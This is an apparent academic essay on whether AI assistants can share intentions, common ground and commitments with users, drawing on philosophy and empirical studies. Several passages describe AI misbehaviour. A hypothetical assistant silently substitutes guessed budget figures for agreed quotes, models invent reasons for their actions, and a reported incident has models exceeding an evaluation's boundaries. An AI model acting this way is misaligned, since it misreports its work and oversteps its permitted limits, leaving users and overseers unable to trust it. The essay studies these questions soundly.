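Shevlin thinks language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He compares mental concepts to the verbs "swim" and "fly". We say that aeroplanes fly, but not that submarines swim, because swimming requires particular kinds of movement. He thinks nausea is like swimming because it depends on a particular kind of body, while belief is more like flying. He also suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence,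 how widely it is used in reasoning and how much emotion it involves. A model has belief-like states about almost every subject, unlike a chess computer, but those it forms during a conversation usually don't last beyond it.

Williams reaches a similar view of intentions. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, his *Intention-like representations in language models?* assesses two kinds of representation in models against five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He finds that these representations are like intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

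If intentions come in degrees, it matters which properties a model's intentions lack. Bratman's account could probably do without the emotional side of an intention, but not so easily without persistence, because it requires each party's intention to last as long as the other's.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers can measure and change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Much of this work concerns belief. Williams explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview that sentences a model treats as true produce different activations from sentences it treats as false. If researchers shift the activations for one kind of sentence towards those for the other, the model starts to answer as if its belief about the fact had changed.

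The best-known evidence of something like an intention comes from a study of rhyming. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a Claude model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found that a pattern of activations representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that the "rabbit" pattern plays the essential role of an intention, because it forms before the action, guides it and causes the outcome it represents.

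This is good evidence of planning, but the plan covers only a few words. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (2026) found that the same ability grew with model size in a family of smaller models. Even the larger models in that family often settled on a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. An assistant working on a two-week application relies mostly on plans that it writes out and rereads. Those plans can still count as intentions, since people also keep to-do lists. But the rhyme experiment shows only that a model can settle on its own next words, and a shared intention has to be about what the two parties will do.

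People can usually tell when they have done something they didn't intend. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test of whether models can do this. The experimenters inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to. It usually said the word was an accident. When they also inserted a representation of that word into the activations from just before it appeared, the model accepted the word as intended more often and sometimes invented a reason for it. The text was the same both times, so the model can't have been judging only by how well the word fitted. It was apparently also using information from its earlier internal state.

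The ability is unreliable, however. In a related test, the best model noticed and named a concept that the experimenters had inserted only about 20% of the time. Having the word "bread" active beforehand may also be closer to having bread in mind than to intending to say "bread". The invented reasons suggest that a model's explanation of what it meant can be wrong even when it draws on its own earlier states.

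Shared intention also requires each party to take account of the other. Yida Chen and colleagues, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), trained simple classifiers to read an open model's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class from its activations. Changing the estimates changed the model's answers, so the model was using them. But a salesperson could make the same guesses about a customer without sharing a plan with her. Bratman's conditions require the assistant to intend that the application be written partly through the biologist's intention. To test for this, researchers could look for a representation of what the user plans to do next, alter it, and see whether the assistant changes its own plan to fit.

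### Who would hold the intention?

Suppose the company replaces the model over a weekend, and the biologist then returns to the conversation. All the old messages are there, but whether she still has the same partner depends on what we take the partner to be.

| Possible partner | What it is | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The weights, which serve every conversation at once | A different partner |
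| The hardware | The machines that process the messages | No lasting partner to begin with, since the machines may change from one message to the next |
| The running instance | The model at work on this one conversation, on whatever machines | A different partner, which has the old messages |
| The thread | A series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | The same partner |
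| The character | The assistant persona that the user seems to be talking to | The same partner, if the new model keeps up the character |

The model's weights are a poor candidate for a partner who shares a user's intention. If the user is applying for a grant, the same weights may be helping her rivals apply for it too, so a single party would intend each of them to win. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because it may change between messages. The philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that the lasting partner is an illusion, since only a written record connects the steps of the conversation.

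Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the text connects a model's processing steps. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results and uses them to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to the stored results from the previous 100 tokens. The plan to end on "rabbit" passes along such links, and readers can't see it in the text until the word appears. If the conversation moves to another machine, the same model can rebuild the stored results almost exactly by processing the text again.

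A different model can't use the stored numbers, because its weights would give them a different meaning. It has to process the conversation from the beginning and form its own states. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch just after the words "His hunger". The new model might plan a different ending and write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." They conclude that if a conversation that switches models contains any minds, it contains one after another. Chalmers prefers to treat the thread as the user's partner, so the partner stays the same throughout.

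The difference would matter to the biologist. Perhaps the first model was drafting the second aim to prepare for a point it planned to make in the summary, but had not written that plan down. The plan would then be lost when the thread continues after the weekend with a new model. If the plan is in the notes, the new model can take it up. That could start a new shared intention, but it wouldn't continue the old one. Bratman also requires the facts that make an intention shared to be largely out in the open. If nobody has told the biologist about the replacement, she is mistaken about whom she is sharing her plan with. Beckmann and Butlin seem to be right about unwritten plans, and the thread is a better guide to written ones.

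There is some reason to think that the character a model plays, or its persona, could have intentions. Beckmann and Butlin describe research on an internal measure of a model's preference for a task. In the ordinary assistant, the measure is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the same model adopts an "evil" persona, the measure is high for phishing. The preference therefore seems to belong to the persona rather than to the weights as such. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that the mind is a persona, either within a single conversation or across all of a model's conversations.

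Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character is not in the model but emerges from the conversation, as the user and the model each predict what the other will do. They compare this to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. We could predict the game by attributing minds to the queen and the bard, but it is simpler to attribute minds only to Roberta and Callum. They argue that no simpler explanation is available with a language model, so the character plausibly has a mind by Dennett's standard. They also argue that this mind can survive a change of model.

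If Keeling and Street are right, the biologist's partner is partly her own creation, which seems to threaten the idea that two parties are sharing anything. Keeling and Street contrast the assistant character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*, whose supposed thoughts we don't need in order to predict what happens. The assistant can return a draft that the biologist neither expected nor wanted, so it is more than an imaginary friend. But Bratman and Gilbert both start from two parties who exist before they share anything, and it isn't clear how to apply their theories to a partner that exists only within the exchange.

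### Are the assistant's goals only borrowed?

The assistant may have the goal of finishing the application only because the prompt says so, but that doesn't rule out an intention, because people also adopt goals on request. If a stranger asks you to hold the other end of a table, you intend to help move it, even if you had no interest in the table until then. The assistant would lose its goal if someone deleted the request, but you would probably also put the table down if you forgot why you were holding it.

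You had a reason of your own for agreeing, such as wanting to be helpful. Frankish would say the assistant can't have one, because it has no needs. But its developers trained it to be helpful, and that lasting disposition could play the same part in its behaviour as a good upbringing does in yours. Bratman, at least, allows the parties to take part for quite different reasons.

A better form of the objection concerns whether the assistant keeps the goal after adopting it. Congdon points out that when a user tells an assistant to act as a villain, or as a program that outputs only code, its apparent beliefs and desires change at once. An intention is supposed to be more stable than this and to rule out conflicting options. People drop a task when the person who asked for it calls it off, so the assistant need not resist every change. But it should be able to distinguish the biologist calling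 off the work from a stray sentence that looks like an instruction.

The biologist could check this without looking inside the model. She might paste in an old email about another proposal, in which a colleague wrote "cut this to one page". An assistant that just follows the latest instruction would shorten the application, while one that was settled on the task would treat the email as background. Or she might ask for a more ambitious timetable that would exceed the funder's limit on project length. We would then expect the assistant to mention the limit or look for an ambitious timetable that fits it.

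An assistant that passed many tests of this kind would have a goal that functioned in many ways like an intention, wherever the goal came from. Barandiaran and Almendros would still say that it had nothing at stake. It might also intend only to get the application finished, and treat the biologist as a source of text and corrections. To share her intention in Bratman's sense, it would also have to plan around her plans, for instance by leaving the section on earlier results for her because she means to write it herself.

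## Can a user and a model build common ground?

Bratman, Gilbert and the theorists of team reasoning all require the parties to have some common knowledge or common ground. For the biologist and her assistant, this might include the project's aims, the length of the summary and the application deadline. Even if the transcript mentions all of these, each party must also be able to rely on the other to take them for granted, and people put a good deal of effort into establishing this in ordinary conversation.

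### How something becomes common ground

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which is what the parties take for granted. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, illustrate this with two people who agree that it will be sunny but haven't settled whether it will be warm enough for the beach. If one says it will be and the other agrees, that also becomes common ground, and the next remark can build on it. When someone opens a conversation with "We should go there", no common ground yet establishes where "there" is.

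Clark studied how speakers find out whether such a proposal has succeeded, a process he and the psychologist Susan Brennan called grounding. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises how it works. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as an acknowledgement, a relevant next remark or continued attention. If the evidence is good enough for the purpose at hand, they move on. If it isn't, either can ask for clarification or repair the misunderstanding. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so they often say something rough and fix it afterwards instead of composing a perfect message.

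Suppose that on Tuesday 2 June the biologist makes a presentation by writing that her department has to approve the application "by next Friday". The assistant replies that three days is tight and proposes leaving out the section on earlier results. It took "next Friday" to mean the 5th, but she meant the 12th. The reply shows how the assistant understood her, so she can see the mistake and repairs it by writing "No, Friday the 12th". The assistant answers that ten days leaves room for the earlier results and puts the section back into the outline. She accepts this by moving on to the budget. Either of them should then be able to write "the deadline" and mean the 12th.

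If the assistant had only replied "Understood", she and the assistant would have carried on with different dates. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a similar failure between two software agents. One tells the other to schedule a meeting for 2 PM and the other confirms, but both wrongly assume they are in the same time zone. A bare acknowledgement is therefore weaker evidence of common ground than a reply that makes sense on only one interpretation. The assistant also has to keep using the corrected date. If it plans the rest of the week around the 5th, her correction has not become part of the common ground, even though it is in the transcript.

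### What is different about an assistant

Suppose the company's system prompt tells the assistant to keep documents short. The assistant cuts the section on earlier results, and the biologist thinks it did so because it found her evidence weak. She can't easily correct this misunderstanding because she can't see the instruction that caused it. A human colleague with secret orders from his manager would create the same problem, but many chat services routinely hide instructions from their users.

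Her correction could also drop out of the context window. Sterken and Kirkpatrick point out that an assistant may then lose track of what a pronoun refers to, drift off the topic or contradict its own earlier advice. If the software keeps a summary, the summary may leave out what mattered most to the user. Stronger models seem to cope better with long conversations. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants could still use earlier evidence deep into a conversation and after the software had compacted it. GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly at every stage. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, got 26 questions right at first, failed them deep into the conversation and got them right again after compaction. The Qwen result suggests that a model can fail to use information that the software has not yet discarded.

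Stored memory creates the opposite problem. Perhaps the biologist mentioned months ago that she was thinking of moving abroad, and the service now inserts a note about this into the conversation. She doesn't know the assistant has this information, so it isn't common ground, just as Betty's visit wasn't common ground between Fred and Barney. İnan and colleagues argue that current agents treat memory as private storage. They recommend recording something as shared only after one party has presented it and the other has accepted it. An assistant could do this by mentioning the note before relying on it.

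People also use their surroundings. Clark and the linguist Catherine Marshall argued that people use shortcuts to decide what they can treat as mutually known, such as whether they are both looking at it, have both heard someone say it, or belong to a community whose members all know it. A colleague in the biologist's office could glance at the same wall calendar, but an assistant may not have today's date unless the software supplies it. The biologist has to put into words much of what the colleague would see. Sterken and Kirkpatrick conclude that a prompt is both a remark and a substitute for shared context. They compare the user to a theatre director who sets the stage and the script before the actor begins, whereas two people would adjust the setting as they talked.

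### Conversational alignment and its limits

Sterken and Kirkpatrick call an assistant conversationally aligned if it follows human practices for handling context and common ground. Their CONTEXT-ALIGN framework lists eleven requirements. For example, an assistant should track how each remark changes what the parties take for granted, keep the common ground of separate conversations apart, and point out likely misunderstandings. It should also let users ask what it is assuming, and carry information over from earlier conversations.

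They suspect that the design of current models prevents them from fully meeting these requirements, mainly because of a dilemma about memory. An assistant that retains too little loses track of the conversation, but one that retains too much may mix up separate matters, for instance by answering a billing question with advice about a software bug the user raised earlier. They compare this to "context collapse" on social media, where one post reaches friends, relatives and colleagues who would each expect something different.

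The dilemma identifies a real difficulty, but it doesn't show that no assistant could overcome it. People also have to remember some things and keep others apart, and Sterken and Kirkpatrick call for a balance. They ran no tests, and some of their claims about models look too strong. They say, for example, that a user can't persuade a model to be sarcastic without getting around its safeguards. Congdon complained of almost the reverse, that an assistant takes on a new character as soon as someone asks. Sterken and Kirkpatrick's remedies also seem modest. They suggest that an assistant confirm which examples the user wants, or ask which of two conflicting instructions matters more. An assistant needs no new kind of memory to ask such questions, so we can look at how often assistants ask them.

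### How often do models check?

Early evidence suggested that training had made models worse at building common ground. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared what people wrote in emotional-support conversations with what OpenAI's models wrote in their place. The models generally used fewer grounding acts (moves that check, confirm or repair understanding) than people did, and often not at the same points in the conversation. The gap was larger in newer models. One model that OpenAI had trained with an older procedure asked follow-up questions about as often as people did.

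*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real logs instead of simulated replies. It used two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, and a third set in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled the grounding acts, and the researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

| Share of that party's turns | With a language model | With a human assistant |
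|---|---|---|
| User repairs a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User restates the request | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely to initiate clarification than the people using them, but human assistants clarified no more often than the models did. A low rate of clarifying questions is therefore weak evidence of a failure to build common ground. The rate of repairs is better evidence, because users had to correct a model six times as often as a human assistant. This comparison is rough, since people brought somewhat different tasks to the models and the human assistants. The models also produced many acknowledgements, which could make users feel understood when they weren't.

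In one set of logs, misunderstandings tended to follow one another. The chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% if the user's previous message had dealt with one too.

The researchers then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests. They trained a small model to predict from a request whether the user would later have to clear something up, and used its predictions to decide whether an assistant ought to clarify, ask a follow-up question or just answer. Existing models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They did almost perfectly when a plain answer was right, but made the appropriate move in only about 2% of the other cases. When the researchers also used the predictor to signal when a small Llama model should ask, Llama's score rose to 54%. Llama could evidently ask questions, but needed help to ask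 them at the right times.

The scores probably exaggerate the problem. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a request that needs clarification, yet a list of common causes would be a reasonable reply. The newest model in the comparison was o3-mini, which is now well behind the best systems.

### Guessing before the request is complete

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user splits a request across several messages. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the user wants to know how long he needs to make 60. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready, then supplies the numbers one at a time. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, using 600 requests across six kinds of task, including writing code and summarising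 documents.

Performance fell by 39% on average when the models received the pieces over several messages. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. The models mostly became less consistent rather than less able. A model's best attempts at a request got somewhat worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

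Laban and Hayashi found that the models often proposed a full answer too early, filled in the missing details with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer. Longer replies contained more assumptions, which the models seemed to confuse with what the user had asked for. In Stalnaker's terms, they treated their own proposals as accepted though the user had not accepted them. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when given the full request at once, 59 when given it in pieces, and 77 when the pieces were restated at the end. The recap probably helped only in part because the model's earlier guesses were still in the conversation.

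The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. This partly supports Sterken and Kirkpatrick's claim that models treat the opening prompt as a fixed frame, though the weight on the last message shows that the frame isn't completely fixed.

Another language model played all the users, supplying at most one new detail per message. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse, because real users wander off the subject and sometimes never supply what the assistant needs. But real users may also immediately point out a wrong guess behind an answer, as the biologist did about the date, and that could help. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model understands. They agree that it isn't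 a failure of capability, and report a method that considerably reduces it.

Newer models still have the problem, though to very different degrees. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared conversations in which users clarified, rejected or revised something with single messages containing equivalent requests. Frontier models did worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or deepen as the conversation continued. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and found that at least one did nearly as well in conversation as it did with a single message.

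Two other results are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 out of 100 on the opening question to 59 on the next, but follow-up questions may simply be harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on an opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, but the automated judge lacked some of the evidence the model had gathered earlier. Both studies measure the quality of later answers, not how often the models checked their understanding, so they don't update Shaikh and colleagues' counts.

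### What people and assistants do over time

In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) asked 32 Hungarian speakers to chat in English with a chatbot on three consecutive days, and analysed the 96 conversations turn by turn. The participants differed in what they initially assumed they had in common with the chatbot. They tended to approach it as if it were human, then changed how they opened and closed conversations, how direct they were, how they managed topics and how they repaired misunderstandings.

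Dombi and colleagues interpret these changes as signs that common ground was emerging. The changes are good evidence that the participants were learning what to expect from the chatbot. They are weaker evidence that the expectations were mutual, because people also learn how to phrase requests to a search engine, which has no expectations of them.

Poelitz and colleagues based their task on older picture-matching experiments with pairs of people, and designed it so that neither partner could succeed alone. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker has to build it from a set of 24, many of them similar. All four puzzles use the same four target pieces in different arrangements, so a pair can agree on names for the pieces and reuse them. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 by text, half as the Helper and half as the Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper could also see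 the Worker's progress.

Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, as human pairs had in earlier research. But they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next. GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", after people had switched to shorter ones. Some people adapted by using the model's identification numbers for the pieces. The researchers expected pairs to compensate with more questions and corrections when the Helper couldn't see the Worker's progress, but found fewer. In one exchange, a person asked whether a move was right. The model replied that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction, whereas a human partner might have asked the person to describe the board.

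The study tested only one model, GPT-4.1, which newer models have surpassed, and it compared its pairs with published results rather than with human pairs doing the same task. The researchers also say that GPT-4.1 sometimes forgot corrections. In their example, a person has to tell it to rotate the same piece in two successive puzzles. The second puzzle had a new target, so a human partner might also have waited to be told.

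### Do people and models need mutual knowledge?

Someone could reply that people don't have common knowledge in the strict sense either. They rely on a public event, as in Lewis's account, or on the shortcuts that Clark and Marshall described, and they often overestimate what others know. By this standard, a transcript seems an excellent basis for common ground, since both parties have access to the biologist's correction.

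This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model fails because it can't represent infinitely many levels of knowledge. It is a weaker answer to the evidence about guessing. Rough evidence is enough for people partly because they usually notice when it has misled them, and ask. Lewis's account also requires the public event to indicate the same thing to both parties. If the assistant also relies on hidden instructions and stored notes, the biologist can't work out from the transcript alone what it will take for granted.

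Poelitz and colleagues suggest that mutual knowledge may be the wrong aim for people and models. A model might repeat a user's name for a puzzle piece only because words tend to recur in text, without sharing a goal or plan with the user. They therefore look at whether the pair coordinate their actions successfully. In *Understanding Is a Process* (2022), Blaha, Abrams and colleagues similarly argue that no single test can establish that one agent understands another, and recommend a series of probes that reveal where understanding breaks down. For example, the biologist could mention "the deadline" after a long discussion of the budget, or ask for a meeting two days before it. If the assistant uses the 12th each time, it has taken up her correction in the way that matters for the application.

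Coordinated action is a sensible aim for anyone designing or relying on an assistant, but it isn't always evidence of common ground. In the puzzle task, a Helper who could see the board could correct a mistake even if the pair had never agreed on what to call a piece. Success is better evidence when the parties can't watch each other, and people and GPT-4.1 did worse in those conditions.

Bratman requires only that the relevant facts be largely out in the open. An assistant could come close to meeting this condition by telling the biologist which date, instructions and stored notes it was working from, and by changing its plans when she corrected them. Gilbert's condition is harder to meet, because even a complete record of the assistant's words would not show whether they expressed any readiness to be committed.

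## Can a model be bound by a commitment to its user?

Suppose the biologist and her assistant agree that the assistant will work out the budget line by line from the suppliers' quotes. It prices half the equipment this way but fills in the rest with round figures, which she discovers later. If a human co-author had done this, she could complain both that the budget was poor and that he had broken their agreement.

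On Gilbert's theory, she could make this complaint because neither party can cancel a joint commitment alone. If the co-author departs from the plan, he owes her an explanation and she may rebuke him. He cannot withdraw unless she releases him. It is not obvious that any of this applies to an assistant.

### Explanation, rebuke and release

If she asks for an explanation, the assistant can easily produce one. It might say that several quotes were missing. But models sometimes invent reasons for their actions, as the experiments with inserted words showed, so she should check the quotes before believing it. A co-author would also owe her the explanation before she asked, since she was relying on him to use the quotes. An assistant that marked the estimated lines as it wrote them would come closer to meeting that obligation than one that gave a good explanation only after she asked.

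She can also tell the assistant off, and it will probably apologise. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, observes that models often treat an apology and praise for a "great new point" as interchangeable ways to keep a conversation smooth, though praise would be an odd reply from someone who had just broken an agreement. The assistant's next actions are better evidence than an apology that it has recognised the rebuke as one. It should go back to the quotes, and perhaps check whether it took a similar shortcut in the timetable.

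If some quotes never arrived, a co-author could ask the biologist whether estimates would do. Her agreement would release him, and he could use estimates without breaking his word. An assistant can ask the same question. But the biologist can abandon the application by closing the window, and few people would think she needs the assistant's permission. Since Gilbert's joint commitments bind both parties, this suggests that the biologist and the assistant don't have one. The assistant might still be bound to her in a one-sided way, as a promise can bind only the person who makes it. If you promise to water your neighbour's plants, he can release you, even if he promised you nothing in return.

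### Who keeps score in a conversation?

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a language model cannot be bound even in this way. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game in which players keep score of one another's commitments. Asserting something commits you to it, and your listeners track what follows from it and judge whether you are entitled to say it. If a colleague tells the biologist that the soil sequencing will cost £9,000, he is committed to a total of at least £9,000, and she can ask him where the figure came from. If he has no answer, she can stop treating him as entitled to the claim.

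In Fenoglio's view, only the biologist keeps score when she talks to an assistant. She uses standards that come from human practices to decide whether its figures are correct. She and other people are responsible for what happens if someone acts on the figures. The figures have no standing in the conversation until a person takes them up, even if only to reject them. The assistant's £9,000 may be wrong, but Fenoglio denies that this is the assistant's *mistake*, because it never undertook a commitment that it could fail to meet. On this view, a more capable model would still undertake no commitments, though that would be easier to forget.

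Greater capability makes no difference for Fenoglio, who treats commitment as a position among others rather than an ability. Those others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and you have to bear the consequences. No behaviour could prove that a model occupies such a position, just as someone who knows the law better than any judge can't sentence a thief unless the state has appointed her.

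The comparison with a judge also shows the limits of the argument, since other people give a judge her position and could give it to someone else. Fenoglio rules out only that a model could gain the relevant standing through its own abilities, and leaves open whether artificial systems could gain it under future institutions. On his argument, then, no improvement to the model could remove the asymmetry, but people might be able to remove it by treating models differently.

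Users already treat assistants as having commitments to some extent. When the biologist writes, "You said you'd use the quotes," she seems to be keeping score, and the assistant seems to do the same when it points out that her new timetable contradicts something she wrote on Tuesday. Fenoglio would say that the assistant has only offered a possible move, which counts only if she accepts it. But a colleague's objection would also achieve little if everybody ignored it. The main difference is that the colleague can then refuse to put his name to the application, complain to the head of department or decline to work with her again. People could give an assistant some of these powers, though they might have good reasons not to.

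### Memory, sanctions and stakes

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that the asymmetry arises because a model does not recognise itself as bound by norms, even though it follows them and adjusts when someone corrects it. If a user corrects a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the model apologises and says Canberra, but it may say Sydney again in a new conversation. Leighton takes this as a sign that the model never took responsibility for its claim or revised it.

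Leighton calls this a difference in kind that better training won't remove, but limits the analysis to current architectures, which leaves open whether a different design could supply what training cannot. The Canberra example depends heavily on memory, which developers can add. İnan and colleagues point to older dialogue systems that kept a public record of shared commitments, separate from each party's private beliefs and plans. If the agreement about quotes were in such a record, the assistant could consult it before finishing the budget, and so could a model that replaced it over the weekend. But a record of a commitment isn't enough to bind anyone, just as a calendar that stores an appointment isn't obliged to keep it. For Leighton, it would also matter whether the assistant treated the entry as something *it* had undertaken.

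Sanctions are also possible. After the trouble with the budget, the biologist might stop the assistant from editing figures without her approval, or the company might retrain it. Fleig-Goldstein describes a similar practice with dogs. An owner who trains a dog not to take food from the table treats it as an animal whose behaviour she wants to change, and it would be a mistake to resent it for breaking a rule. Retraining an assistant seems closer to this than to blame, and could make the assistant more reliable without making it accountable.

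It is harder to say whether an assistant could have anything at stake. A co-author who abandons the budget may lose a friend or damage his reputation. Developers could keep a public record of whether an assistant honors its agreements, and give it less work when the record gets worse. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably reply that this wouldn't harm the assistant, since it doesn't maintain itself and has no interests. Yet we hold companies to their contracts partly by fining them, and a company feels no pain when it pays. Perhaps an assistant would have enough at stake if it could lose something and tended to act to keep it. The comparison with companies is imperfect because a company acts through people who care about losing its money.

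### Commitment as doing one's best

Fleig-Goldstein thinks some behaviour could show a commitment. He starts from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's view that someone committed to a norm can fall short of it, but must be prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism when she does, and to try to do better. He wants a test for this that doesn't require reading beliefs or desires off a model's activations, which he thinks will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

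His test is whether a system has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal. A system has this capacity if, when its constraints change, it changes its strategy and continues to do as well as it can under the new ones. Constraints include limits on time and memory, and misleading text in a prompt. He argues that the capacity is necessary and sufficient for commitment to the goal. To apply the test to the budget, the biologist could block the assistant's access to one supplier's website. We would expect a committed assistant to look for the price elsewhere or ask her for it, and to use the supplier's own quote once she restored access.

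Commitments of this kind come in degrees. One vegan eats meat if a restaurant serves nothing else, while another refuses it even when starving on an island. Fleig-Goldstein counts one commitment as stronger than another only if every constraint that defeats the first also defeats the second, and some constraints defeat only the second. In the grant application example, a human co-author might abandon the budget after a bereavement but never because the conversation had grown too long, while the reverse might be true of an assistant. If so, neither would be more committed than the other by this standard.

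He concludes that current models have genuine but limited commitments. GPT-3 might agree when a user said that 3 + 3 was 7, whereas GPT-4 still answered 6. He reads GPT-4's answer as a limited commitment to norms of rationality. As an example of failure, he describes a user asking an image model for a room with no elephant. The model draws an elephant, apologises when the user points this out, and then draws another.

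The cause of a failure also matters. Fleig-Goldstein says that if you agree to write a paper with a colleague, losing your spouse may excuse you from it, but becoming absorbed in a new Lego hobby won't. He suggests that a failure is excusable when the agent couldn't reasonably have improved whatever caused it, and blameworthy but forgivable when the agent could have. If the agent cannot improve enough, we should stop holding it responsible and restrict what it does. If the agreement about quotes had dropped out of the assistant's context window, that might excuse the assistant, unless it could have kept notes. If the assistant went back to round figures after several corrections, the biologist would do better to take the budget away from it than to keep rebuking it.

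Critics may find the test too easy to pass. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it fetched bread when empty and ordered more when the bread ran out. He adds that such a weak commitment wouldn't make the toaster responsible for anything.

The test has a more serious limitation as a reply to Gilbert, because an assistant could pursue a finished budget through every obstacle and still owe the biologist nothing. It might even carry on after she told it to stop. A vegan, similarly, need not owe her veganism to anyone and can give it up without asking. We could get closer to a commitment *to the biologist* by giving the assistant the goal of keeping agreements until the other party releases it. It would then stick to the quotes when a template offered a shortcut, and stop as soon as she said estimates were fine. If it did this reliably, it would behave much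 like a person bound by an agreement. Fenoglio could still deny that it owed her anything, but only on the basis of its position among people, not its behavior.

### Feeling committed without an agreement

People can feel committed without having agreed to anything. If a colleague stays late because she is counting on your half of the work, you may feel you ought to finish it, although you never said you would. In 2017 the philosophers John Michael and Alessandro Salice applied this minimal sense of commitment to robots. They argued that researchers should look for ways to measure and influence how committed people feel to robot partners, because feeling committed could make people more patient when a robot isn't working smoothly and more willing to put effort into teaching it.

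In these cases, the person feels committed to the robot. The biologist might similarly feel bad about abandoning an application that she and the assistant had worked on for days. That feeling is weak evidence that she owes the assistant anything, since it can arise whether or not she has a partner who could hold her to a commitment.

Developers could try to build a counterpart to the minimal sense of commitment into the assistant, so that it gave more weight to a task when the user was visibly relying on it. If the biologist had mentioned that she was showing the figures to her head of department on Friday, such an assistant would have warned her before giving up on the quotes. It would not need a concept of obligation to do this, so this is a more attainable aim than commitment in Gilbert's sense. But the minimal sense would not give the biologist standing to complain if the assistant failed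 to warn her.

### Is the company bound instead?

If nobody can hold the assistant to the agreement, perhaps the biologist can hold the company to it. Leighton attributes responsibility for what a model says to its developers, the businesses that deploy it and its users. Fenoglio takes a similar view of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models went beyond the boundaries of an evaluation while pursuing their assigned goal. He argues that human institutions had to answer for the breach because people had chosen the goal, the permissions and the boundaries.

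This seems right about who must answer for damage, but it doesn't follow that the same people are parties to the agreement about the budget. Nobody at the company knows about her application on soil fungi. Bratman would require the company to intend that it and she write the application together. It has no such intention, and it hasn't expressed any readiness to write the application with her. The company has presumably undertaken to provide a working service, but it could do that even if her budget were still full of round figures.

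A company could take on more than this. A shop assistant who promises delivery by Friday can bind the shop if its owner has authorised her to make such promises, even if the owner has never heard of the customer. An AI company could likewise authorise its assistant to make agreements in the company's name, and the biologist could then demand a proper budget from the company. She would be working with the assistant but holding the company to the agreement, whereas in Gilbert's cases the person who stops halfway to the bank is also the one who must answer for stopping.

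The biologist is accountable too, because she will submit the application. If the funder finds that half the prices were guesses, she can't excuse them by saying that the assistant had agreed to use quotes.

### What models do with their own agreements

We can test whether an agreement affects what a model later does, whatever we conclude about obligation. *When Plans Collide*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, divides joint planning into three stages based on Bratman's theory. The parties find out what they need to know about each other, agree on a joint plan, and then each act in line with it. The paper tests pairs of models in a game where they share resources but have private projects. Models working alone found the best solutions, but pairs consistently failed to reach them, and they failed at every stage.

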